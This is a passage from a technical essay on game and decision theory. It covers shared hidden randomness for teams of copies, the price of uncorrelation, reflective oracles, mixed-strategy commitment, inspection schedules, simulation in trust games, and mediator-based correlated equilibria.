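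A theorem by the mathematician J. B. Rosen helps explain why private coins fail here. It guarantees a Nash equilibrium if each player's set of strategies is closed, bounded and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in that player's own strategy (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025, *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*). Concave means that a strategy halfway between two others earns at least the average of what those two earn. In the coffee-shop game, a fair private coin is halfway between "always first" and "always second". Against a randomising Bob, it earns 2.25 while the other two earn 4.5 each, so the payoff isn't concave. With a shared coin, the halfway strategy also earns 4.5, and the concavity condition holds.

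Leon and colleagues also prove that checking the condition is NP-hard if a player's payoff is a polynomial of degree three or more in that player's own probabilities. Three copies responding to the same input are enough for the degree to reach three.

Checking directly for an equilibrium is no easier. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists, even to within a very small error, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall, as in Alice's game with Bob. With shared hidden bits, the answer is always yes, because every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

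*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) applies the same remedy to contests between teams. Each team's members choose their actions using what they observe and random numbers that the whole team shares. The shared numbers make each team's set of strategies convex, and without convexity such a game may have no equilibrium. The two teams' numbers are independent, so a team learns nothing about its opponent's choices from its own numbers.

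### How large the gain can be

Alice's shared bit raises her guaranteed payoff by an eighth, from 4 to 4.5. To find how much larger the gain can be, we need to compare the best a team can do with and without a common coin.

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the relevant solution concept, the team-maxmin equilibrium, in 1997. A game has *n* players, of whom *n* − 1 form a team with a common payoff *U*. The last player is an adversary whose interests are directly opposed to the team's. The teammates can agree on their probabilities in advance but must toss their own coins. If teammate *i* takes action *aᵢ* with probability *sᵢ*(*aᵢ*), the team can guarantee itself

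*v*(private) = max over *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁ of min over *a*ₙ of Σ *s*₁(*a*₁) ⋯ *s*ₙ₋₁(*a*ₙ₋₁) · *U*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the teammates' actions. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, compare this with the case in which a device draws a combination of actions from any joint distribution *P* and tells each teammate her part:

*v*(shared) = max over *P* of min over *a*ₙ of Σ *P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁) · *U*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ).

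They call the ratio of *v*(shared) to *v*(private) the price of uncorrelation. In the coffee-shop game, it is 4.5/4, or 1.125.

A team-maxmin equilibrium always exists, even in the coffee-shop game, because the definition counts the teammates as separate players. It is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Teammates who reach an equilibrium without a common plan may do far worse. In three-player matching pennies, the first two players can guarantee themselves 25 cents a round by flipping separate fair coins, half of what a hidden shared coin would give them. But if both show tails while the third player shows heads, they win nothing, and neither can gain by switching alone.

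The gap widens quickly in larger versions of this game. The adversary names one of *m* options, and the team scores 1 if all *n* − 1 teammates name that option and 0 otherwise. With shared bits, the teammates can all name the same randomly chosen option and succeed with probability 1/*m*. They can't guarantee more, because the probabilities of agreeing on each of the *m* options add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/*m*.

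If the teammates use private bits, the adversary names the option on which they are least likely to agree. The probability of agreeing on an option is the product of the teammates' probabilities for it. The smallest of these *m* products can't exceed their geometric mean, and each teammate contributes a factor of at most 1/*m* to that mean, because her own probabilities add up to 1. The team therefore succeeds with a probability of at most 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹, which it achieves if everyone chooses uniformly. The price of uncorrelation is

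(1/*m*) / (1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹) = *m*ⁿ⁻².

With four players and ten options, three teammates succeed one time in ten if they share hidden random bits, and one time in a thousand if each randomizes privately. A team with a fixed policy never succeeds, because the adversary names a different option. A team also never succeeds if it uses shared bits that the adversary can read, so it would do better to randomize privately.

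### A limit on the gain

Basilico and colleagues prove that the price of uncorrelation is at most *m*ⁿ⁻² in any game with *n* players and *m* actions each, provided that payoffs are never negative. Their proof turns any shared-randomness strategy into one that uses only private coins. One teammate takes each action as often as she did before, and each of the others chooses uniformly among the actions she sometimes took. If the original strategy produced some combination of actions with probability *P*, the first teammate now plays her part with probability at least *P*, and each of the other *n* − 2 plays hers with probability at least 1/*m*. The combination therefore still occurs with probability at least *P*/*m*ⁿ⁻², so the team keeps at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of its original payoff whatever the adversary does.

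Identical copies with the same input can't use this method, because it gives one teammate a different rule from the rest. They can use one from Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*. Suppose *k* copies with a shared string all take action *a* with probability *P*(*a*). Without the string, each copy takes *a* with a probability of at least

(*P*(*a*)/*m*ᵏ⁻¹)^(1/*k*).

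All *k* copies then take it together with probability at least *P*(*a*)/*m*ᵏ⁻¹. These minimum probabilities never add up to more than 1, so the copies can always satisfy them. A team of *n* − 1 players has *k* = *n* − 1, so the guarantee is the same as before.

Schulman and Vazirani note that there is no guarantee if each copy simply takes each action as often as it did with the shared string. The problem is rare actions. If two copies with a shared string take some action together 1% of the time, two copies that each take it independently 1% of the time will both take it only once in 10,000 trials. With two actions to choose from, the root in Schulman and Vazirani's method raises each copy's probability to about 7%, so both take it once in 200 trials.

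For the coffee-shop game, the guarantee is 4.5/2, or 2.25, the same as the payoff from two fair coins. Alice gets 4 without shared bits because she can fix a shop in advance and lose little when Bob finds it, whereas in the naming game the team loses everything if it is found out.

A ratio can make a small difference look large. The three teammates with ten options do a hundred times better with shared bits, but their chance of success rises by less than ten percentage points. Schulman and Vazirani measure the difference instead of the ratio, and call it the defensive gap. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and a team of *k* players can guarantee *v* with shared hidden bits, the gap is at most

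(1 + *v*)(1 − *m*¹⁻ᵏ).

This is the same limit in another form, since adding 1 to every payoff makes them all non-negative.

Their example of a large gap is a contest between two teams of *k* players who each show heads or tails. If both teams are unanimous, they play matching pennies. If only one team is unanimous, it wins 1, and if neither is, the game is a tie. A team with a hidden shared coin is always unanimous and at least breaks even on average. If its members have only private coins and the other team responds to their probabilities, the best they can do is toss fair coins. The opponents then all show the same face, and the first team wins only if all its members happen to show the face that beats it, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. It loses 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ on average, which is 0.5 for a team of two and 0.998 for a team of ten.

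### Games in which agreement matters less

These examples are worst cases, in which a team that fails to agree gets nothing or loses. Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation in games with random payoffs, with 100 games for each combination of three to five players and various numbers of actions. The average was close to 1. In three-player games with many actions, it settled at about 1.15. The true figure may be lower, because they could only estimate the private-coin payoff from below. The average rose with the number of players but did not rise steadily with the number of actions.

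When payoffs are random, the outcome seldom depends entirely on agreement, so these averages are weak evidence about problems designed around it. In one type of structured game that Basilico and colleagues tested, a model of firms competing on price, shared randomness did seem to become more important as the number of actions grew.

Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, find a much lower limit for a class of games about travel. A team of agents crosses a road network while interceptors add a cost α to roads of their choice. In the simplest case, there are *m* separate roads and one interceptor. The team pays 1 for each road it uses, however many agents take it, and another α if the interceptor is there. Agents who share hidden bits all take the same random road and pay 1 + α/*m* on average. If *n* agents choose roads independently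 and uniformly, they use

*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ)

different roads on average, and their cost is higher by this factor.

The factor is 2.71 for three agents and ten roads, compared with 100 for three teammates with ten options in the naming game. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference to what the adversary can do. Their interceptors can slow the agents down but can't stop them, whereas one wrong guess in the naming game leaves the team with nothing. If α is small, the agents can reduce the factor further by agreeing on one road in advance and accepting a loss of 1 + α. With three agents and ten roads, this loss is smaller than the loss from choosing independently when α is below about 2.3.

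Orzech and Rinard show that in a general network, for large α, the price of uncorrelation is proportional to the number of agents or the size of the minimum cut, whichever is smaller. The minimum cut is the smallest number of roads whose removal would separate the start from the destination. The price therefore grows at most linearly with the number of agents, while in the naming game it grows exponentially.

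Shared bits can also make a good strategy easier to find. Basilico and colleagues note that a team with a correlation device acts as a single player, so it can find its best strategy by linear programming, which is efficient relative to the size of the payoff table. If the teammates have only private coins, the payoff contains products of their probabilities, and finding the best strategy is as hard as the hardest search problems in NP.

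### What teammates learn after they separate

Copies can't use a shared string to learn what the others have seen since they separated. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish two devices that can help a team in a game with several moves. A correlation device gives each teammate a complete plan before play begins, as a shared string does for copies. With a communication device, teammates also report what they observe during play and receive instructions for their next move.

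Celli and Gatti show the difference between communication and correlation devices by adding a spy to the naming game. The adversary names an option first, and the spy sees it but has no move of her own. If she can report to a communication device, her teammates always name the right option and the team scores 1. With only a correlation device, she can't pass on what she saw, and the others succeed with probability 1/*m* when there are *m* options. With three teammates besides the spy and ten options, the team scores 1 with communication, 0.1 with shared bits and 0.001 with private coins.

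A team can need only a few shared bits. Celli and Gatti prove that a team with a correlation device always has an optimal strategy that mixes a small number of plans, which grows linearly with the size of the game. Selecting among *N* plans takes at most log₂ *N* bits of entropy, so a thousand plans require no more than ten. However, finding the right plans can again be as hard as the hardest search problems in NP, whereas a team with a communication device can find its best strategy efficiently.

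### Reflective oracles

So far, the shared strings have come from a programmer or from the agent's own memory. In a formal model of agents that reason about one another, they can come from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle alone. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced oracles that answer questions about programs which consult the same oracle. The answers may be random, and each must be correct given how the oracle answers everything else.

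A program can query an oracle on whether the program itself returns 1 with a probability of at least one half, and then return 1 if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is correct, because the program then always returns 1. An oracle that always answers no is also correct. So is one that answers yes exactly half the time, because the model allows either answer when the probability is exactly one half. But an oracle that answers yes a quarter of the time is wrong, because the probability is then below one half and the answer should always be no.

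The probability of a yes can therefore only be 0, ½ or 1. The set of reflective oracles has gaps for the same reason that a game can have several separate Nash equilibria. When agents who follow causal decision theory choose their actions by consulting such an oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, and each answer acts as a private coin flip.

Taylor later described a version with shared coins in *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles*. A single random draw fixes the answers to all the machines, so the answers may depend on one another. The distribution of draws is reflective if every answer a machine might receive is correct given that the machine received it. A machine may not ask about its own answer, which rules out paradoxes like the liar paradox. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists and that any mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective, so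 the gaps disappear.

If each machine queries which action would be best for its player, the reflective distributions exactly match the game's correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a way of drawing a private recommendation for each player so that no player can gain by ignoring the one they receive. Such recommendations can also help players with different goals, as mediators do in mechanism design.

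Taylor doesn't discuss the coffee-shop game, but we can apply the model to it. If Alice's copies are two separate machines, the oracle may toss a fair coin to send both to the first shop or both to the second, while telling Bob to choose at random. A copy told to go to the first shop knows that the other is there and expects 4.5, so it obeys. But the oracle may equally well send everyone to the first shop every day, which earns Alice 4, or give all three separate coin tosses, which earns her 2.25. The model allows shared randomness but doesn't guarantee that the oracle will use it to Alice's benefit.

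The result is better if the copies are one machine, so that both receive a single answer. They can't ask where to go to meet each other, because that depends on their own answer. They can ask which shop would be better if both went there, which depends only on Bob. Write *q*₁₂ for the probability that the oracle sends the copies to the first shop and Bob to the second, and so on. The copies obey only if *q*₁₁ ≤ *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₂ ≤ *q*₂₁, since they want to avoid Bob. Bob obeys only if *q*₂₁ ≤ *q*₁₁ and *q*₁₂ ≤ *q*₂₂, since he wants to find them. Together these give

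*q*₁₁ ≤ *q*₁₂ ≤ *q*₂₂ ≤ *q*₂₁ ≤ *q*₁₁,

so all four probabilities equal one quarter. Alice gets 4.5, and Bob's recommendation tells him nothing about where the copies are going.

The secrecy here follows from the equilibrium conditions, but only because machines in Taylor's model can query the distribution of another machine's answers and not the answer it actually received. Bob therefore knows the odds, as an Omega does when it has the program without the string. If he could read the copies' answer from the oracle, he would meet them every time, and Alice would be back to 4.

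## Commitment, or gaining by being predictable

Unlike Alice, who gains in the coffee-shop game because Bob can't tell where her copies will meet, a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets rich because Omega can predict its choice. Game theorists study gains from being predictable under the heading of commitment, which means fixing a policy that others can see before they act. A player can also commit to a random policy, so that others know the probability of each action but not which one was drawn.

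### Committing to an action or to odds

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. In the games now named after him, a leader commits to a strategy she cannot back out of, and a follower sees it and chooses his best reply. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage of committing with a small game. The leader picks the row, and her payoff is listed first.

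| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, Up earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and goes Left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, he goes Right and she gets 2. Merely announcing Down would not work, because she would still gain by switching to Up, and he knows it.

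She can do better by committing to a probability for each move. If she plays Down with probability 0.51, the follower earns 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he still goes Right. She gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and she can get as close as she likes to 2.5 by moving the probability of Down towards one half.

This is Newcomb's problem with smaller numbers. Up is two-boxing, Down is one-boxing, and Right is filling the opaque box. The $1,000,000 becomes 2, the $1,000 becomes 1, and the follower earns 1 for a correct prediction. The leader's payoff of 2.5 corresponds to the $1,000,500 that an agent can approach when Omega fills the box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice.

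In general, let *u*(σ, *t*) be the leader's expected payoff when she plays the distribution σ and the follower plays *t*, and let *b*(σ) be the follower's best reply to σ. If several replies are equally good for him, assume he picks the one she prefers. The two kinds of commitment are then worth

*v*(pure) = max over actions *s* of *u*(*s*, *b*(*s*)),

*v*(mixed) = max over distributions σ of *u*(σ, *b*(σ)).

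An action is a distribution that gives one action probability 1, so the second maximum covers everything the first does and can't be smaller.

Conitzer warns that committing to a distribution differs from choosing at random which action to commit to. Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between Up and Down, and shows the follower the result. He responds to the action he sees, so she gets 1 from Up or 2 from Down, an average of 1.5. The averaging argument applies here, and she would do better to commit to Down outright. She gets the additional half only if the follower has to respond knowing the odds but not the result.

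A leader who can commit to odds also does at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) note in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, she can commit to the strategy she plays there. Committing to an action does not guarantee this, because a player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors always loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to odds brings no gain, because the most a player can guarantee when her opponent knows her odds equals her equilibrium payoff.

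Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. Conitzer explains that in a correlated equilibrium both players must be willing to follow their recommendations, while a leader who commits to a joint plan needs only the follower to be willing, because she has bound herself to her own part. With fewer conditions to meet, the best payoff she can get can't be lower. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players.

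In a two-player game, the leader's best odds are easy to find. For each reply the follower could make, the leader finds the odds that earn her the most among those that make that reply the follower's best. She then chooses whichever of these odds earn her the most. Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that each search is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

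### An inspector's schedule

Inspections are a practical case in which one side announces its probabilities but keeps the random outcome secret. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) studies an inspector who can announce his mixed strategy in advance to someone who has promised to perform a duty.

Suppose a factory gains 1 by dumping waste on a day without an inspection and loses 4 if an inspector catches it. Dumping costs the inspection agency 10 if nobody notices and 5 if an inspector does, including the cost of the visit. A visit to a factory that obeys the law costs 1. If the agency visits with probability *p*, dumping earns the factory

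(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*,

so it obeys whenever *p* is above one fifth.

| Agency's policy | What the factory does | Agency's average daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Dumps one day in six | 1.67 |
| Visits every day | Obeys | 1.00 |
| Visits on just over 20% of days, chosen in secret | Obeys | 0.20 |
| The same, but the factory learns each day's draw | Dumps on every day without a visit | 8.20 |

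Even without commitment, the agency visits on a fifth of days, because that is its probability of visiting in the Nash equilibrium. Commitment changes what the factory does. If the factory always obeyed, an agency free to choose each morning would skip the visit to save its cost, and then dumping would pay. So in equilibrium the factory dumps just often enough to make visits worthwhile. An agency that has committed keeps visiting even though the factory never dumps.

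The agency needs to make its commitment to the schedule public and keep each day's draw secret. If the factory doesn't know that the agency is bound to its schedule, it has no reason to stop dumping altogether. If it knows the day's draw, the published odds don't deter it at all, and the agency would do better to visit every day.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers guards whose actual assignments partly leak to an attacker. In its experiments, the defender does considerably worse by ignoring the leak. The paper also proves that a central step in computing the best schedule is NP-hard. In the factory example, suppose the factory learns the draw on a random fraction λ of days. The agency then loses about 0.2 + 8λ a day if it keeps to its schedule. Once λ passes 10%, the agency loses less by visiting daily, which requires no secrecy.

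When a schedule runs over several days, the visits themselves also reveal information about it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and an inspectee who can count them. If the inspector has one visit for two days and uses it on the first, the second is unguarded. Suppose the inspectee gets 1 for a successful violation and −1 for a detected one, and let *p* be the chance of a visit on the first day. Violating on the first day gets him 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting gets him *p*, since he can violate safely on the second day if the visit has already happened. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, which is von Stengel's solution for this case.

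If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspectee acts legally as long as any visits remain. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 1/2 from a detected one. Without commitment, the inspectee violates on the first day with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector commits, the inspectee waits, and the average loss falls to 1/3, which comes from the cases in which the inspector has used up his visit.

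Los Angeles airport and the United States Coast Guard have used randomised schedules of this type. The planner may not know whether an attacker has watched long enough to learn the odds. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of these security games, the best odds to commit to are also Nash equilibrium odds, so the guards can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has studied it.

A mechanism designer, who writes rules for other people's interactions, commits in the same sense by publishing a rule. For example, an auctioneer may announce that the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 80, the price is 80. After reading the bids, she would rather charge 99, but bidders who expected that would have bid less. Such a rule usually fixes payments as well as actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a leader who commits to both can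 find her best commitment efficiently when there is only one follower.

### The trust game

The follower in these examples sees the leader's odds for free. Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if seeing them costs something. In their trust game, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
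|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob gains by sending one that defects on anyone who trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose she can pay 2 to simulate the robot before deciding.

In the first case, the simulation reveals the robot's actual action. If Bob's robot always cooperated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bob would then be tempted to make it defect. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. If the robot defects with probability *d*, Alice earns 20 − 120*d* on average by trusting it blindly and 20(1 − *d*) − 2 by simulating it and walking away if it would defect. These are equal at *d* = 0.02. If she simulates 80% of the time, Bob earns 20 on average whether his robot cooperates or defects. Alice earns 17.6 and Bob 20, so both do much better than without simulation.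 Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2023 that this kind of simulation helps both players in every game where Bob's best commitment to an action would make both better off than any Nash equilibrium.

Now let the simulation reveal only the probability *x* that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it is worth

20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 120*x* − 100

to Alice, which is positive if *x* is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. To recover her fee as well, she needs an *x* of at least 102/120, or 85%. But she has already spent the fee when she learns *x*, so she will trust any robot that meets the lower figure. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than 83.3% of the time. At that rate Alice gains nothing by trusting it, so paying for the simulation leaves her 2 worse off. She stops simulating, and they are back in the original game, where she walks out.

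This happens with any positive fee, however small. If Alice could see the odds for free, Bob would be an ordinary Stackelberg leader. He would commit to cooperating about 83.3% of the time and earn 33.3, compared with 20 for always cooperating, while Alice would earn almost nothing. The theorems about mixed commitment show that the leader gains, and here that gain comes at the follower's expense.

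Bob would like to commit to being more generous. If he could guarantee in advance that his robot would cooperate 90% of the time, Alice could pay the fee to check and still earn 6, and he would earn 28. But nothing binds him before she pays, and once she has paid, he has no reason to leave her more than she needs.

### Partial trust

Trust survives if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot fully. Kovařík and colleagues add an option of partial trust, which pays both players 10 if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice 25 and earns Bob 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell which level of trust she has chosen. Partial trust is worth

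10*x* − 25(1 − *x*) = 35*x* − 25

to Alice. This equals the value of full trust when 85*x* = 75, so at *x* = 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper prints 88.3%). If Bob goes below that rate, Alice switches to partial trust and his payoff drops from 29.4 to 11.8. So he stops there, and Alice still expects to earn 5.9 before paying her fee.

Alice would not pay the fee to simulate if every robot cooperated 88.2% of the time, because she could trust the robot partially without simulating it and expect the same 5.9. In equilibrium, Bob therefore sends an always-defecting robot 8% of the time. Alice simulates the robot 31% of the time, and then either trusts it fully or walks out. The rest of the time, she trusts it partially without simulating it. Alice averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2. Bob sends defectors at a rate proportional to the fee, and with these payoffs Alice benefits from the arrangement as long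 as the fee is below about 4.8.

| What Alice can learn for a fee of 2 | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's odds, without the option of partial trust | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's odds, with the option of partial trust | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| The robot's action, with or without that option | 17.6 | 20 |

### When seeing the odds helps both players

Kovařík and colleagues prove four theorems about how simulation affects the players' welfare. They count simulation as helpful if, for every sufficiently small fee, it creates an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

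One theorem generalises the collapse of trust. If Bob's robot can observe what Alice does before it acts, and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players, then Alice seeing its odds is never helpful in this sense. Bob can plan to treat her harshly after every choice but the one he wants, and give her no more for that choice than she could have secured anyway, so she gains nothing by looking. The simple trust game is an example, because a robot that gets a chance to defect already knows that Alice has trusted it.

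Graded trust makes the odds useful under two conditions. Some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does, and Bob must value full trust enough not to settle for less. In the example, Alice risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, a ratio of 0.4, and risks 100 to gain 20 with full trust, a ratio of 0.2.

Another theorem covers games in which the players must coordinate before they can trust each other. In one example, Alice and Bob each name one of two ventures or opt out for a payoff of 1. If they name the same venture, they play a trust game in which Alice can still walk away with 9 in the first venture or 10 in the second, while Bob loses 99. Without simulation, Bob would defect and Alice would walk away, so Bob opts out, and Alice does too. Alice has a reason to simulate Bob's robot because doing so reveals which venture it will name as well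 as how often it will cooperate. The theorem requires the players to prefer different ventures, as they do here, and Bob to stand to lose enough if trust fails.

The last theorem, on privacy, is that in some games both players gain if Alice can see the odds, but not if she can see the action. Kovařík and colleagues construct such a game from the partial-trust game by letting Bob opt out and adding the password that protects his profits. If Alice could foresee the robot's action, she would also learn the password, so Bob would opt out, leaving both worse off than if Alice walked out. If she sees only the odds, they can still cooperate.

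Simulation can add helpful equilibria without removing bad ones. When it reveals only the odds of each action the robot might take, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because Alice learns nothing by simulating if Bob always sends the same robot. Deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so probably no simple test covers every case.

### Public odds and a secret draw

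Commitment helps an agent when someone responds favourably to its policy, so the agent wants that policy to be visible. If someone would respond unfavourably to its action, the agent gains from hidden bits and wants to conceal the draw. It can do both by publishing the distribution and hiding the draw, as the inspection agency does. In the coffee-shop game, Alice gets 4 from a pure commitment, by fixing a shop, and 4.5 from a mixed commitment, by using a hidden shared bit.

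A single inspector can make the draw alone, but several inspectors may need shared bits. Suppose a visit to the factory takes two inspectors, each costing the agency 0.5, and they can't contact each other in the morning. If they hold the same secret list of dates, they arrive together on 20% of days and the agency still loses 0.2 a day. If each instead makes a private random draw, each must go on about 44.7% of days for both to be there on 20%. The factory obeys in either case, but the agency now spends 0.447 a day, mostly on inspectors who arrive alone. The agency can publish the 20% rate but must keep the list secret. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem doesn't randomize, so it has no draw to keep secret.

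### Updateless choice as commitment

If Newcomb's problem is a Stackelberg game, one-boxing may be less a theory of rational choice than a theory of which commitments to make. Demski and Garrabrant similarly describe updateless decision theory as advice to do whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 on heads as though it had signed a contract to do so before the coin toss. An agent that heard about the game before the toss would sign such a contract, because signing raises its average from $100 to $5,050.

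On this reading, causal and updateless theorists need not disagree about much, since a causal agent will also bind itself if it gets the chance in time. Suppose a blackmailer predicts his victims well and threatens only those who will pay. Anyone who can visibly rule out paying should do so, whatever decision theory they follow, because he will then not threaten them. This works only if the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy. If he has already bound himself to threaten everyone, he is the leader, and a victim gains nothing by refusing.

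The reading also explains why updateless choices can look perverse when the time comes to act. A leader who has committed to Down always wishes she could switch to Up, which would earn her 1 more. The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb problem is an extreme case. An agent can take the right-hand box for $100 or the left-hand box for nothing. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent would go right. The agent sees the bomb. Under updateless reasoning, the agent should still go left and burn, because a policy of going left saves $100 in almost every case. Schwarz considers this advice insane. Someone who regards going left as a commitment can agree that the act is terrible and still think that the policy was a good bet.

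The commitments a causal agent actually makes don't fully reproduce updateless choice, because the agent may face the predictor without having had a chance to commit. Suppose Omega scanned the agent yesterday, filled the box or left it empty, and describes the problem only today. A causal agent that can bind itself today will commit to taking one box for every prediction made from now on. It has no reason to include yesterday's prediction, because no commitment it makes today can change what Omega has already done. An updateless agent takes one box whether the prediction was made yesterday or is made later.

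One could answer that the agent should act as it would have committed to act, given the chance. This restores the agreement but loses the feature that made commitment uncontroversial. A Stackelberg leader gains because she has actually bound herself and the follower has seen it, whereas an agent that follows a hypothetical commitment gains because it was already running a one-boxing program when Omega examined it. That is a good reason to build such a program, but causal and updateless theorists already disagreed about whether it is also a reason for the agent to forgo $1,000 today.

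The gap may matter little to people, since hardly anyone has been able to predict their earlier selves accurately. It does matter for shared hidden bits, because copies taken by surprise can work out which policy they would have committed to, but not which random bits they would have generated.

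## Shared secrets in mechanism design

An inspection agency can send its own staff on a secret schedule, but many designers have to coordinate people with goals of their own, who will follow a secret random instruction only if doing so serves those goals. Game theorists have studied such instructions since 1974, when the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium.

### A mediator's private recommendations

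In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or dare. The payoffs below come from *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

| | Second yields | Second dares |
|---|---|---|
| First yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, which is unfair to the one who yields. In the third, each driver tosses a fair coin and averages 2.5, because they crash a quarter of the time. If a public coin toss decided who yields, each would average 3.

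Now suppose a trusted mediator draws a pair of moves from a distribution μ that both drivers know, and tells each driver only his own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither driver can gain by disobeying when the other obeys. In general, for every player *i*, every recommendation *aᵢ* and every alternative *a′ᵢ*,

Σ μ(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) · [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(*a′ᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

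where the sum runs over the other players' possible moves *a*₋ᵢ. Writing Y for yield and D for dare, the first driver's two obedience conditions are

(4 − 5) · μ(Y, Y) + (1 − 0) · μ(Y, D) ≥ 0 if the mediator recommends yielding,

(5 − 4) · μ(D, Y) + (0 − 1) · μ(D, D) ≥ 0 if the mediator recommends daring.

So μ(Y, Y) can't exceed μ(Y, D), and μ(D, D) can't exceed μ(D, Y). The second driver's conditions are the same with the roles exchanged.

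A mediator who draws (Y, Y), (Y, D) and (D, Y) with probability one third each meets all four conditions. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so he expects 2.5 whether he yields or dares. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, so he gets 5 by daring, the highest payoff in the game. Each driver averages 3⅓, more than with the public coin. No correlated equilibrium gives the pair a larger total, because only (Y, Y) pays them more than 6 together, and the conditions limit its probability to one third.

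The extra third of a point depends on privacy. If both drivers could see both recommendations, each would dare whenever the mediator drew (Y, Y).

Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked 100 students to design such recommendations for computerised players that obey only when it is in their interest. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, a public signal is enough, and 79% of the students found the best fair design within five attempts. In two versions of Chicken, which need private recommendations, only 18% and 30% did, though more than 90% found some design that the players would obey. The two versions differ only in the payoff for yielding to a driver who dares, and raising it from 1 to 2 increases the highest probability with which a mediator can recommend (Y, Y) from one third to one half.

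### Honesty as well as obedience

In many problems the players also know things that the designer doesn't. Roger Myerson extended Aumann's idea to these cases in 1982. Each player sends the mediator a private report of what he knows, called his type, and the mediator then recommends an action to each in private. Write μ(*a* | *t*) for the probability that the mediator recommends the actions *a* after the reports *t*. A player of type *tᵢ* must not gain by reporting some other type *t′ᵢ* and then replacing each recommendation *aᵢ* with an action δ(*aᵢ*) of his own choice:

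E[Σ μ(*a* | *t*) · *uᵢ*(*a*, *t*)] ≥ E[Σ μ(*a* | *t′ᵢ*, *t*₋ᵢ) · *uᵢ*(δ(*aᵢ*), *a*₋ᵢ, *t*)],

where E averages over the other players' types and each sum runs over the recommended actions.

The condition has to cover lying and disobeying together, because a mechanism can deter each alone and still fail to deter the combination. Suppose a skilled worker earns 5 from a hard task and 2 from an easy one, and the firm can't see which task a worker does. The firm recommends the easy task to anyone who reports being unskilled and pays them a subsidy of 1. A skilled worker who is honest and obedient gets 5. She would get 3 by lying and obeying, or 2 by telling the truth and disobeying. But if she claims to be unskilled and does the hard task, she gets 6.

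### Monitoring the monitor

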